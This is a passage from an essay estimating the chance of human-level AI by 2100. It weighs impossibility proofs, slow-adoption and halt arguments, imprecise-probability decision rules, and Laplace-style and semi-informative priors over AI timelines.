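The margin ε can be tiny, and her method needs to work only some of the time. If even this easier task is intractable, learning to match people fully must be too.

To prove that Ingenia's learning problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, you get samples of yes-or-no questions with their answers, and you have to decide which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. If Ingenia had a learning method that worked, you could run it on these samples. Beating the coin toss would show that a perfect program exists, and repeated failure would show that none does. Her method would then solve the intractable problem, so she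 can't have such a method.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the last step of the proof. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the samples in the coin-tossing problem can come from any source that a computer can simulate efficiently, so a method could work on human behaviour and still fail on those samples. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Guerzhoy also points out that the proof would work just as well with "labelled photographs" in place of "human behaviour". It would then show that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, is intractable, although computers learned to do this in 2012. It would also show that learning to tell dark images from bright ones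 is intractable.

Guerzhoy considers a possible repair to the theorem. People can follow all sorts of procedures with pen and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and no learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. But no human colleague could predict it either, so a machine could fail at this and still match humans. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. The theorem still shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s and which is no reason to lower an estimate for 2100.

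### Possible, but nobody has the ideas

In 2009, Aaronson estimated that superhuman AI was "a few thousand years" away, based on how slowly the field had moved. He told Yudkowsky that researchers in the 1960s had thought of computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, but had since learned that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. According to the transcript, MIRI's *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*, he used the figure to convey that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning the wait could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

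To turn this into a rough probability, suppose he had a median wait of 3,000 years and gave about a two-thirds chance to a wait between 300 and 30,000. If the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, the 91 years from 2009 to 2100 are this many standard deviations below the median:

log₁₀(3,000 ÷ 91) ≈ 1.52

About 6% of the curve lies below that point, so he would have given about a 6% chance by 2100.

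Yudkowsky replied that someone who is truly unsure of the exponent should expect to wait about as long as the field has already existed, which in 2009 meant another 50 or 60 years. He also suggested that a figure like 5,000 years expressed how hard the problem felt and wasn't really an estimate of time. Aaronson said this was "basically correct".

Aaronson went further in *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), writing that he should have taken more seriously the chance that AI would start to transform civilisation within a decade. He had thought that "thousands of years" was an admission of ignorance, but because he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, he was in practice forecasting that nothing much would happen. He added in his defence that Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen the route either. Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary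 key to AI, but the progress came from making neural networks bigger.

Mikhail Belkin, who later co-wrote the *Nature* article arguing that AGI had arrived, commented on Aaronson's post. He wrote that learning theory in 2010 suggested such progress should be impossible in the foreseeable future, and that radically new methods could have taken "100 if not 1000 years". He concluded that researchers had greatly overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence.

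Another commenter, the physicist Mark Srednicki, still held Aaronson's old position. He wanted to see an AI find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem from elementary facts alone, and he noted that ChatGPT hadn't even learned to multiply. AI has since proved much harder results, including the Navier–Stokes one, though his exact test would need a model that had never read the known proof. A sceptic can reply that mathematicians had already posed the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer could check the answer, whereas someone looking for a missing idea about intelligence has neither advantage.

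Recent experiments on AI research give this reply some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus credit for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on. A second model given one of the tasks made nearly all the same mistakes.

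In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. More importantly, a weakness in the models of 2026 is poor evidence about the models of 2060. Narayanan, who worked on the study of the two papers, has written that AI could overcome these limitations soon.

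### Fast progress, slow replacement

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades. They said they were describing the median outcome and didn't give probabilities.

They divide the path from the laboratory to the wider economy into steps. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* lists these as invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. The examples and limits below come from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*.

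| Step | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A product that usually works may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the products | Individuals making simple apps | Users need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
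| Diffusion | Organisations, laws and norms change | Software personalised for each user | Reorganising firms and changing laws is slow |

Faster invention does little to speed up the later steps. Invention may also depend on those steps, because AI can learn some things only from use in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers needed data from real roads, and safety limited how much they could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences, or wherever new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing and economic policy.

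*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades show how much data AI needed at the time, and future AI may need much less. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that such figures often include mundane uses. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

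The AI Futures forecasters care much less about hospitals than about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research at once. If that research leads to superintelligence, they expect it to overcome the other bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor think many limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows that self-improving AI could break his framework, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He cites software as a precedent, since many companies still need human engineers even though AI now writes nearly all their code.

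Slow adoption on its own doesn't lower the probability of human-level AI. If a company built the desk machine described earlier and the economy took 50 years to absorb it, human-level AI would exist throughout those 50 years. Suppose a forecaster holds the expert panel's median answers, which work out at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. If AI takes 35 years to replace most desk workers once the machine exists, she should give that replacement a 60% chance by 2100, because the machine would have to exist by 2065. The chance falls to 40% if the delay is 50 years and to 20% if it is 61 years, but her probability for the machine itself by 2100 stays at 80%. Some of the AI researchers who put full automation of labour after 2100 may have had such a delay in mind.

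Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about the capability. In November 2025 they published a joint essay with the *AI 2027* forecasters in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it the two Princeton researchers expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs "at least for the next 50 years". If those include many desk jobs, human-level AI won't arrive before about 2075. They don't forecast what happens after that, though they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. So they haven't committed to a low probability for 2100.

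Their doubts also depend on counting people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. A person who can use the machine should rarely do worse than the machine alone, so by this standard AI could do almost all intellectual work and still not outperform people. This is a much higher bar than most forecasters set for human-level AI.

One of the joint essay's predictions has already proved wrong, at least in mathematics. All its authors, including the *AI 2027* forecasters, expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's model produced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the essay.

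Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes experiments with 6,923 people in which AI was more persuasive than world-championship debaters. It was also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This comes close to refuting the prediction, but donors may not think that giving to charity is against their interests. The AI's advantage came largely from the speed and volume of its messages. After coaching, expert humans could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

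In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of AI's effects on society will be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. If so, we should expect AI to replace workers slowly, but this gives little reason to think human-level AI is unlikely by 2100.

### Stopping, or being unable to continue

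Even if human-level machine intelligence is technically easy to build, it won't arrive if humanity dies out first. In his 2008 essay *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson described human progress as a few fragile victories "against a backdrop of malice, stupidity, and greed". When earlier civilisations collapsed, others started again, but he feared that a modern collapse could leave no survivors, though he gave no probability for this.

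A collapse would keep the chance of human-level AI by 2100 low only if it were both severe and lasting. Most catastrophes of the size the expert panel considered, which kill more than a tenth of humanity, would probably leave enough engineers and factories for research to resume within a few decades. Only extinction, or a collapse from which industry didn't recover, would reliably prevent human-level AI this century.

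A deliberate halt looks more feasible than it did when Chalmers wrote. A few companies with very large data centres train the most advanced models, and some of their leaders have called for a slowdown. Narayanan warned in his 2026 talk that the political backlash would be stronger if AI researchers simply accepted that machines would do much of their work. He also thinks regulating research that AI carries out with no human involvement is more tractable than limiting computing power. But banning such research alone would leave human researchers free to continue, so it might only delay human-level AI.

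A full halt would have to last for 74 years. Suppose governments stopped all the relevant research today, the agreement had a 2% chance of failing each year, and human-level AI followed soon after a failure. The chance of its arriving by 2100 would be about

1 − 0.98⁷⁴ ≈ 78%

To keep the chance that enforcement fails by 2100 below 20%, the yearly chance of failure would have to be under 0.3%. Enforcement would probably also get harder with time, because better algorithms would let a secret project succeed with fewer chips.

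### What it takes to stay below 20%

The table shows what someone who relied on a single obstacle would have to believe. It leaves out low estimates based on the history of other technologies.

| Obstacle | Who has argued for it | What it lowers | What gives a probability below 20% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | Landgrebe and Smith; van Rooij and colleagues | Capability and use | More than 75% confidence that the argument is right, if she would otherwise say 80% |
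| Missing ideas | Aaronson in 2009 | Capability and use | Five more major ideas, at an average of one every 30 years; or two, at one a century |
| Slow adoption | Narayanan and Kapoor | Mainly use | No human-level AI before 2076, then less than a 0.9% chance each year |
| Halt or collapse | Aaronson in 2008, on collapse | Capability and use | A complete halt now, with less than a 0.3% chance of failing each year |

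The figures for missing ideas assume that major ideas arrive at random. At a rate of one every 30 years, we should expect about 2.5 by 2100. There is a 24% chance of at least four and about a 10% chance of at least five. So a sceptic has to think that AI is at least five such ideas away from matching people, or that they come much less often than every 30 years. She also has to assume that AI won't help find them.

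She can avoid being so sure of any one obstacle by combining several. Suppose she gives a 10% chance that human-level AI is impossible and a 40% chance that a halt or a collapse prevents it for the rest of the century. If neither is the case, she gives a 35% chance that researchers will find the missing ideas by 2100. Her total is then

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.35 ≈ 19%

This is probably the most defensible way to reach an estimate below 20%, but it depends heavily on the 35%. If she raised that figure to 80% and kept the same doubts about possibility and politics, her total would be 43%.

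A 20% chance spread evenly over 74 years is about 0.3% a year, or 3% over the next ten years. Someone who holds that view must be confident that the researchers who expect automated AI research within a few years are wrong, or that it won't lead to human-level AI for a long time. If she instead puts most of the 20% in the next ten years, she must believe that if current methods fail, researchers are unlikely to find better ones in the following 64 years. Each belief needs its own evidence. Aaronson was right that nobody in 2009 could show that human-level AI was near, but he says he was wrong to treat that as a reason to think it was far away.

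## The case against giving a single probability

The arguments so far lead to estimates for 2100 that run from just under 20% to just over 90%. Some philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists object to combining these into any single number. They think that when evidence is this thin, a person should hold a range of probabilities, and that one number, even a sensible one, would misdescribe her beliefs.

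### Two coins

You would probably give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads on 50 of 100 tosses and to a possibly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) uses a similar pair to explain the philosopher James Joyce's distinction between the balance of evidence (which way it points) and its weight (how much of it there is). The balance is the same for both coins, but the evidence about the first has much more weight.

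People who favour single numbers reply that the difference shows up when you learn more. Suppose you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. If the untossed coin lands heads once, your credence in heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 67%. One more head from the familiar coin raises it from 50% to about 50.5%. Your credence about the familiar coin is more *resilient*, so your probabilities taken together reflect the difference, although the 50% figure alone doesn't.

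That still doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. In a famous puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if red is likelier than blue, and the second only if blue is likelier than red. No single set of probabilities fits both. Either these people are making a mistake or their beliefs contain something that such probabilities leave out. (A duller explanation is that they suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn.)

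In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, where people know the probabilities, as in roulette, from *uncertainty*, where they can't measure them. John Maynard Keynes counted "the obsolescence of a new invention" as uncertain, along with the price of copper in twenty years' time. *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) quotes his view that for such matters "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". Whether human-level AI will arrive by 2100 is also uncertain in Knight's sense.

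### Halpern's review

The coin example comes from a review of one of the estimates that Karnofsky relied on. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson forecast AGI from how long comparable developments have taken. He was unsure which of many models to use, so he gave each a starting weight, lowered the weights of those that made AGI likely by now, and averaged the results. This gave a probability of about 20% that AGI will be developed by 2100.

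Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell and one of three academics who reviewed the work, thought the estimate for 2036 was probably as reasonable as any other, if Davidson had to give just one. But he objected that a single probability can't distinguish a coin we know to be fair from one we know nothing about, and that averaging the models had discarded that information. He also suspected that ten clever people would think of factors Davidson had missed. His own suggestions included a government hostile to AI research, and a country that attacks a rival to stop it from getting AGI first. Halpern would keep the whole set of probability functions, each with a weight, and choose the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action.

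Davidson answered that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis. To compare decision rules, he would have had to list possible actions and value each of them for different arrival dates. He agreed that averaging suits only people who want to maximise expected utility, and worked out a small example in which the choice of rule matters:

| Payoff | If AGI comes soon | If AGI is a long way off |
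|---|---|---|
| Investing in safety research | 3 | 0 |
| Keeping the money | 1 | 1 |

Of five equally weighted probability functions, four place AGI far away and one places it near. Investing is worth 3/5 on average and not investing is worth 1, so a person who maximises expected utility keeps her money. Her maximum regret is 1 if she invests and 2 if she doesn't, so a person who minimises maximum regret invests. Halpern's objection therefore affects decisions, but only for people willing to give up maximising expected utility.

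### Imprecise credence

An *imprecise credence* is a belief represented by a set of probability functions, P, instead of one. For any event X, the set gives two summary figures:

lower probability of X = the lowest p(X) for any p in P

upper probability of X = the highest p(X) for any p in P

The upper probability of X always equals 1 minus the lower probability of "not X". If the range for human-level AI arriving by 2100 is 20% to 90%, the range for it not arriving by then is 10% to 80%. These are ranges of probabilities, whereas the 80% interval described earlier is a range of years. The middle of a probability range is no more likely to be right than its ends, because the probabilities in the set have no weights unless someone adds them, as Halpern would.

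The statistician Peter Walley explained such ranges in terms of prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if human-level AI exists by 2100. A person with a credence of exactly 55% should buy it at any price below $55 and sell it at any price above. A person with a range of 20% to 90% should buy it below $20 and sell it above $90, but can decline to trade at prices in between.

Someone who won't give a single probability may be unsure what she believes. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes this from the case where she knows what she believes but declines to narrow it to one probability. Joyce thinks she is right to decline when the evidence is poor, because imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Holding a set of probabilities also helps with the earlier puzzle, in which the same ignorance gave 25% by 2100 on a scale of waiting times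 and 75% on a scale of speeds, because she can keep both distributions instead of choosing a scale.

When evidence E comes in, each member of the set updates separately by the usual rule:

p(X | E) = p(X and E) ÷ p(E)

We can think of the set as a committee made up of Ines and Karl from the earlier example, plus a sceptic and an enthusiast. The last column gives their credences if 2060 ends without human-level AI.

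| Member | Arrival by 2060 | Arrival by 2100 | Arrival by 2100, given none by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| Karl | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| Ines | 70% | 80% | 33% |
| Enthusiast | 85% | 90% | 33% |

The range moves from 20–90% to 11–75%, and Karl replaces the enthusiast at the top. You couldn't have worked this out from 20% and 90% alone. Ines and Karl agreed about 2100 but end up 42 points apart.

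### Deciding with a range

A committee still has to act when its members disagree. Suppose a government is considering a 20-year, $20 billion programme to prepare for human-level AI. If such AI arrives by 2100, the country will suffer $60 billion of damage without the programme and none with it. These figures are invented, and the example ignores interest and assumes the preparations stay useful until 2100.

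| Result in $ billion | AI arrives | AI doesn't arrive | Expected at 20% | Expected at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Don't fund | −60 | 0 | −12 | −54 |

A single probability makes the decision easy, because the programme is worth funding if the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2100 is above one third. The range of 20% to 90% leaves the decision open because it includes figures above and below that threshold.

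The worst-case rule scores each option by the lowest expected value that any committee member gives it. Funding scores −20 and not funding scores −54, so the government should choose funding. The other well-known rule, which Levi calls *E-admissibility*, permits any option that is best according to at least one member. The sceptic would keep the money and the other three would spend it, so the government may do either.

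The worst-case rule can treat two programmes differently even when funding either one has the same net effect. Imagine a second programme that also costs $20 billion but, instead of preventing damage, earns $60 billion if human-level AI arrives. Funding it still leaves the government $40 billion better off if human-level AI arrives and $20 billion worse off if it doesn't, so anyone with a single probability would treat the two programmes alike. But the worst-case rule rejects the second programme, because funding it has an expected loss of $8 billion at a probability of 20%, while doing nothing costs nothing. Minimising the largest regret avoids this reversal. For both programmes, wrongly funding costs at most $8 billion in expectation and wrongly refusing costs up to $34 billion, so the government funds both.

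Levi's rule can also be surprisingly strict. If the first programme had a third option, a $6 billion pilot that would prevent $16 billion of the damage, Levi would exclude it because it is not the best option at any probability. Doing nothing is better than the pilot below one third, and the full programme is better above one third. Walley would allow the pilot, since neither alternative beats it across the whole range. The pilot is better than doing nothing above 37.5% and better than the full programme below about 32%. A real committee would probably be drawn to this compromise. Levi objects that nobody on the committee thinks the pilot is the best option, which is a good objection, at least if the pilot teaches the government nothing.

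### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks no rule for acting on a range of probabilities is acceptable. He concludes that a perfectly rational person assigns a single probability to each claim, though he doesn't claim that the evidence always determines which number is correct.

His argument uses two bets, which I have adapted here to human-level AI by 2100. You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that your opinion won't change in between.

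- Bet A: you lose $10 if it arrives and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it arrives and lose $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees you $5. Anyone with a single credence takes at least one of them, since A is favourable below 60% and B is favourable above 40%. If your credence instead ranges from 20% to 90%, the expected value of A runs from −$7.50 to $10 and that of B from −$5 to $12.50. The permissive rule then lets you decline each bet when it is offered, so you may turn down both and pass up a certain $5.

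Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets. You could always bet according to the midpoint, here 55%, but evidence that can't justify an exact credence can hardly justify an exact price for a bet. Or refusing A could narrow your range to the probabilities that made refusal sensible. By that rule, putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident of rain, although you had learned nothing about the weather. Or you could be required to follow a plan of taking B if you refuse A. Elga's example is Sally, who cares only about money and has just refused A. Bet B now offers her exactly what it would have offered if A had never existed, so it is hard to see why refusing it would now be irrational.

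The worst-case rule escapes Elga's objection, as he conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule can foresee that if she takes A, she will also take B, because that turns a possible loss into a sure $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B as well and end with nothing, so she takes both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* (2014), defends imprecise credences against Elga on similar grounds. Bradley and Steele, in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014), argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and allow that a rational person may refuse both bets. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), counts such sequences of bets as evidence for imprecise credences, because our intuitions about them are more complicated than Elga allows.

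The problem disappears if both bets are offered as a package, because every member of the committee prefers taking both to taking neither. A government can often judge its choices together in this way. The problem returns if one ministry judges a programme that pays off when AI comes, another judges one that pays off when it doesn't, and each refuses.

### Learning that widens the range

Elga also mentions that the worst-case rule can require a person to pay to avoid relevant information. This happens because of *dilation*, in which new evidence widens a probability range. The philosopher Roger White devised the best-known example.

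Suppose your range for some claim X is 20% to 90%. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. She writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side, then tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 50%.

You look at the coin and see "X" facing up. That side is heads if X is true and tails if X is false, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in X, which ranges from 20% to 90%. If you had seen "not X" instead, your credence in heads would range from 10% to 80%. Either way, looking at the coin changes your credence in heads from exactly 50% to a wide range.

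Now suppose that before looking you can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. With a 50% chance of heads, the bet's expected value is $2.50. Once you have looked, its worst-case expected value is −$5 or −$7.50, depending on what you saw, and you would refuse it. You know this in advance, so you should be willing to pay up to $2.50 not to look.

White takes dilation as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. He argues that if you know you will soon have a wide range whatever happens, you should have it already. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual defence, that no member of the committee does anything unreasonable. Seeing "X" is good evidence of heads for a member who is 90% sure of X, and evidence of tails for a member who is 20% sure. They had agreed on 50% only because the coin was fair. This explains the widening well enough, but it is still strange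 for a rational person to pay not to look at free evidence.

### A range that never narrows

The opposite trouble affects people who start with a very wide range. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if X is true

If a discovery is four times as likely in a world where human-level AI is coming by 2100 as in one where it isn't, it should move a range of 20% to 90% to one of 50% to about 97%. A range of 1% to 99% becomes roughly 4% to 99.7%. A range of 0% to 100% doesn't change, because multiplying odds of zero by four still gives zero. Someone who starts with that range out of modesty therefore can't learn anything from ordinary evidence, however much she collects.

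Walley accepted this consequence. He considered the full range a trivial model of complete ignorance, and pointed out that slightly narrower ranges can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that nobody's beliefs ever call for the full range. A more drastic remedy is to dismiss committee members who gave the evidence a very low probability. All of these replies require a judgement about who belongs on the committee, which is awkward for anyone who adopted a range because a single number seemed arbitrary. Both ends of a range of 20% to 90% are open to the same objection, since it is hard to say, for example, why the lower one should be 20% rather than 15%.

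Ranges are also hard to grade. Under a *strictly proper* scoring rule, a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports what she really believes. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, build on a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities, such as ranges. A forecaster who always answers "0 to 100%" is never wrong, and there is no perfect way to penalize her for giving such a wide range.

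### Whether policy should use such numbers at all

Another objection applies to ranges as well as single figures. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents by similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no comparable precedent. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids with a physical model, but no such model exists for AI. The third way is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, and in the 2022 tournament the estimates of experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 or more.

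A forecaster's good record on other questions does little to justify trusting their estimate here, because scoring barely detects exaggerated small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows every true probability but never reports less than 1%. A standard scoring rule would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of showing that she does worse than someone who reports the true probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that when a democratic government burdens particular people, for example by restricting the release of AI models, it owes them an explanation that doesn't depend on somebody's hunch.

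Only part of this argument applies to human-level AI by 2100. The point about small risks doesn't, because neither 20% nor 90% is small, and if a forecaster tends to say 90% when she should say 20%, her record on questions that resolve quickly will soon show it. The lack of close precedents is still a problem, but a lesser one, because forecasters can compare AI with other ambitious technologies. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it, either.

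Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on estimates too. She asks how much they think restricting AI development would increase the risk, and which range they mean when they favour policies compatible with "a range of possible estimates". Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, offers the war in Ukraine as a case where numerical forecasts helped. The site's users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 45% in late January 2022 and 70% by February 11, while one news outlet ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" in early February. Russia invaded on February 24. The example shows that a forecast can be useful without a clear precedent, but those forecasters had fresh news every day and got their answer within weeks.

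Her first point is stronger. Even if the government in the funding example refuses to name a probability, it must still decide whether to fund the programme. If it cares only about expected cost, not funding the programme makes sense only when the chance of arrival is below one third. Leaving that judgement unstated doesn't make it better founded and makes it harder for the public to challenge, which ought to bother anyone who accepts the democratic argument.

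Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some policies make sense on any reasonable estimate, and a range is a good way to find them. Preparation prevents $60 billion of damage if human-level AI arrives, so it is worth $12 billion at 20% and $54 billion at 90%. The whole committee supports the programme if it costs less than $12 billion, and nobody does if it costs more than $54 billion, so in either case the government can stop arguing about the probability. If the programme costs $20 billion, the decision depends on the probability, and the range alone doesn't settle it. The government then has to adopt something like the worst-case rule, with its oddities, or take a weighted average of the members' estimates, which produces a single probability again.

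A single timeline distribution already expresses doubt about the date, and a lot of it if the distribution is wide and leaves some probability for "never". A set of distributions also lets us test whether a decision would stay the same under another defensible distribution. The set has to contain whole distributions, because a range for 2100 alone can hide the disagreement that matters. If the committee were just Ines and Karl, both would give 80% for 2100. But if the preparations would be useless after 2040, the relevant probability is the one for 2040, which Ines puts at 50% and Karl at 5%. The same $20 billion programme would then be worth $30 billion by Ines's estimate and $3 billion by Karl's.

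## What starting probability the history of technology supports

A forecaster needs a starting probability, or *prior*, whether she reports one distribution or several. A prior is the probability she assigns before considering a given body of evidence, which here is how good today's AI is. Someone who thinks ambitious inventions usually take centuries will draw a different conclusion from the same benchmark scores than someone who thinks they usually take decades.

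The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the terms *outside view*, for a forecast based on how similar cases went, and *inside view*, for one based on the details of the case at hand. METR's time horizons and Cotra's biological anchors belong to the inside view. The most thorough outside view is Davidson's 2021 report *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Halpern reviewed and which put the probability of AGI by 2100 at about 20%. It asks us to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether AGI exists yet. She has to estimate the probability of AGI from that information.

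### Tossing a coin since 1956

Muehlhauser and Salamon had a simpler model, in which AI research is a coin of unknown bias, tossed once a year starting after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Heads means that human-level AI arrives, and so far every toss has come up tails.

If the chance of heads is p, then N tosses in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and average over them:

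P(N failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᴺ dp = 1 ÷ (N + 1)

The same formula gives 1 ÷ (N + k + 1) for a run of N + k failures. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that k more tosses fail after N have failed already, which is (N + 1) ÷ (N + k + 1). What remains is the chance of at least one success:

P(success within k more trials) = k ÷ (N + k + 1)

This is *Laplace's rule of succession* for a run of failures. Laplace used the rule to ask how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far.

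The first toss was in 1957. If we count 2026 as a failure, N is 70, and 74 tosses remain through 2100. The chance of success by then is 74 ÷ 145, or about 51%.

The answer is close to a half mostly because 2100 happens to be about as far ahead of us as 1956 is behind us, so it is weak support for the even chance that writers such as Ord once favoured. The same rule would have given 62% at the end of 2010, 76% at the end of 1990, and over 99% at the end of 1956. In effect, it gives whatever has lasted X years an even chance of lasting about X more. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for another month, which ignores what we know about other buildings.

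The rule's early forecasts are worse. Before the first year of research, it gives a 50% chance of success in that year and a 91% chance (10 ÷ 11) within ten years. Nobody in 1956 should have been that confident that a new field would reach its most ambitious goal within a decade, though some of its founders nearly were. The rule gives these figures because it uses no information about the task, so, as Davidson notes, it would make the same predictions about building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat.

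The length of a trial also matters. With one trial every two years, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%. With monthly trials, it is 99%. Today's forecast for 2100 barely changes, from 51.0% with yearly trials to 51.4% with monthly ones, because both the past and the future now contain many trials. But a rule whose first-decade forecast depends on the length of a trial is a poor guide to what anyone should have believed at the start, and today's forecast is that starting belief updated on seventy years without success.

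The estimate from Laplace's rule also falls sharply if we allow some chance that AGI is impossible. In an online discussion, *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson considers someone who starts with 20% on "impossible" and 80% on Laplace's rule. Seventy years of failure are certain if AGI is impossible, but Laplace's rule gave them a probability of only 1 in 71. By the end of 2026, "impossible" therefore has about 95% of the weight, and the total chance of success by 2100 is under 3%. Since a modest doubt turns one of the most optimistic priors into one of the most pessimistic, we shouldn't give much weight to the 51% that Laplace's rule produces on its own.

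### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the coin but replaces the assumption that the first toss has a 50% chance. In his version the first trial succeeds with probability 1/m, and after N failures the next one succeeds with probability

1 ÷ (N + m)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which m is 2. Multiplying the chances of failure year by year, as before, gives

P(success within k more trials) = k ÷ (N + m + k − 1)

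Davidson calls the result a *semi-informative prior* because the forecaster uses knowledge about comparable projects to set m. The forecaster also has to choose a start date and define a trial. Shorter trials are no longer a problem, because anyone who switches from years to months also has to lower the chance of success in each trial.

If m is 300, the chance of success is 3% in the first decade and 25% in the first century. At the end of 2020, after 64 failures and with 80 years left, the chance of success by 2100 was 80 ÷ 443, or about 18%. At the end of 2026, it is 74 ÷ 443, or about 17%.

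If the yearly chance of AGI started at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure have lowered it only to 1 in 370. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from a few failed decades, so people who give it a very low probability can't justify that by pointing out that researchers have been trying since 1956. They must have thought the problem extremely hard to begin with, or have other evidence.

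The table gives the chance, as of the end of 2026, that human-level machine intelligence arrives by 2100. Davidson tried a start date of 1800 because of the Industrial Revolution, and one of 2000 because computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable around then.

| Chance on the first trial | Counting from 1800 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% | 51% | 73% |
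| 1 in 100 | 19% | 30% | 37% |
| 1 in 300 | 12% | 17% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 6% | 7% |

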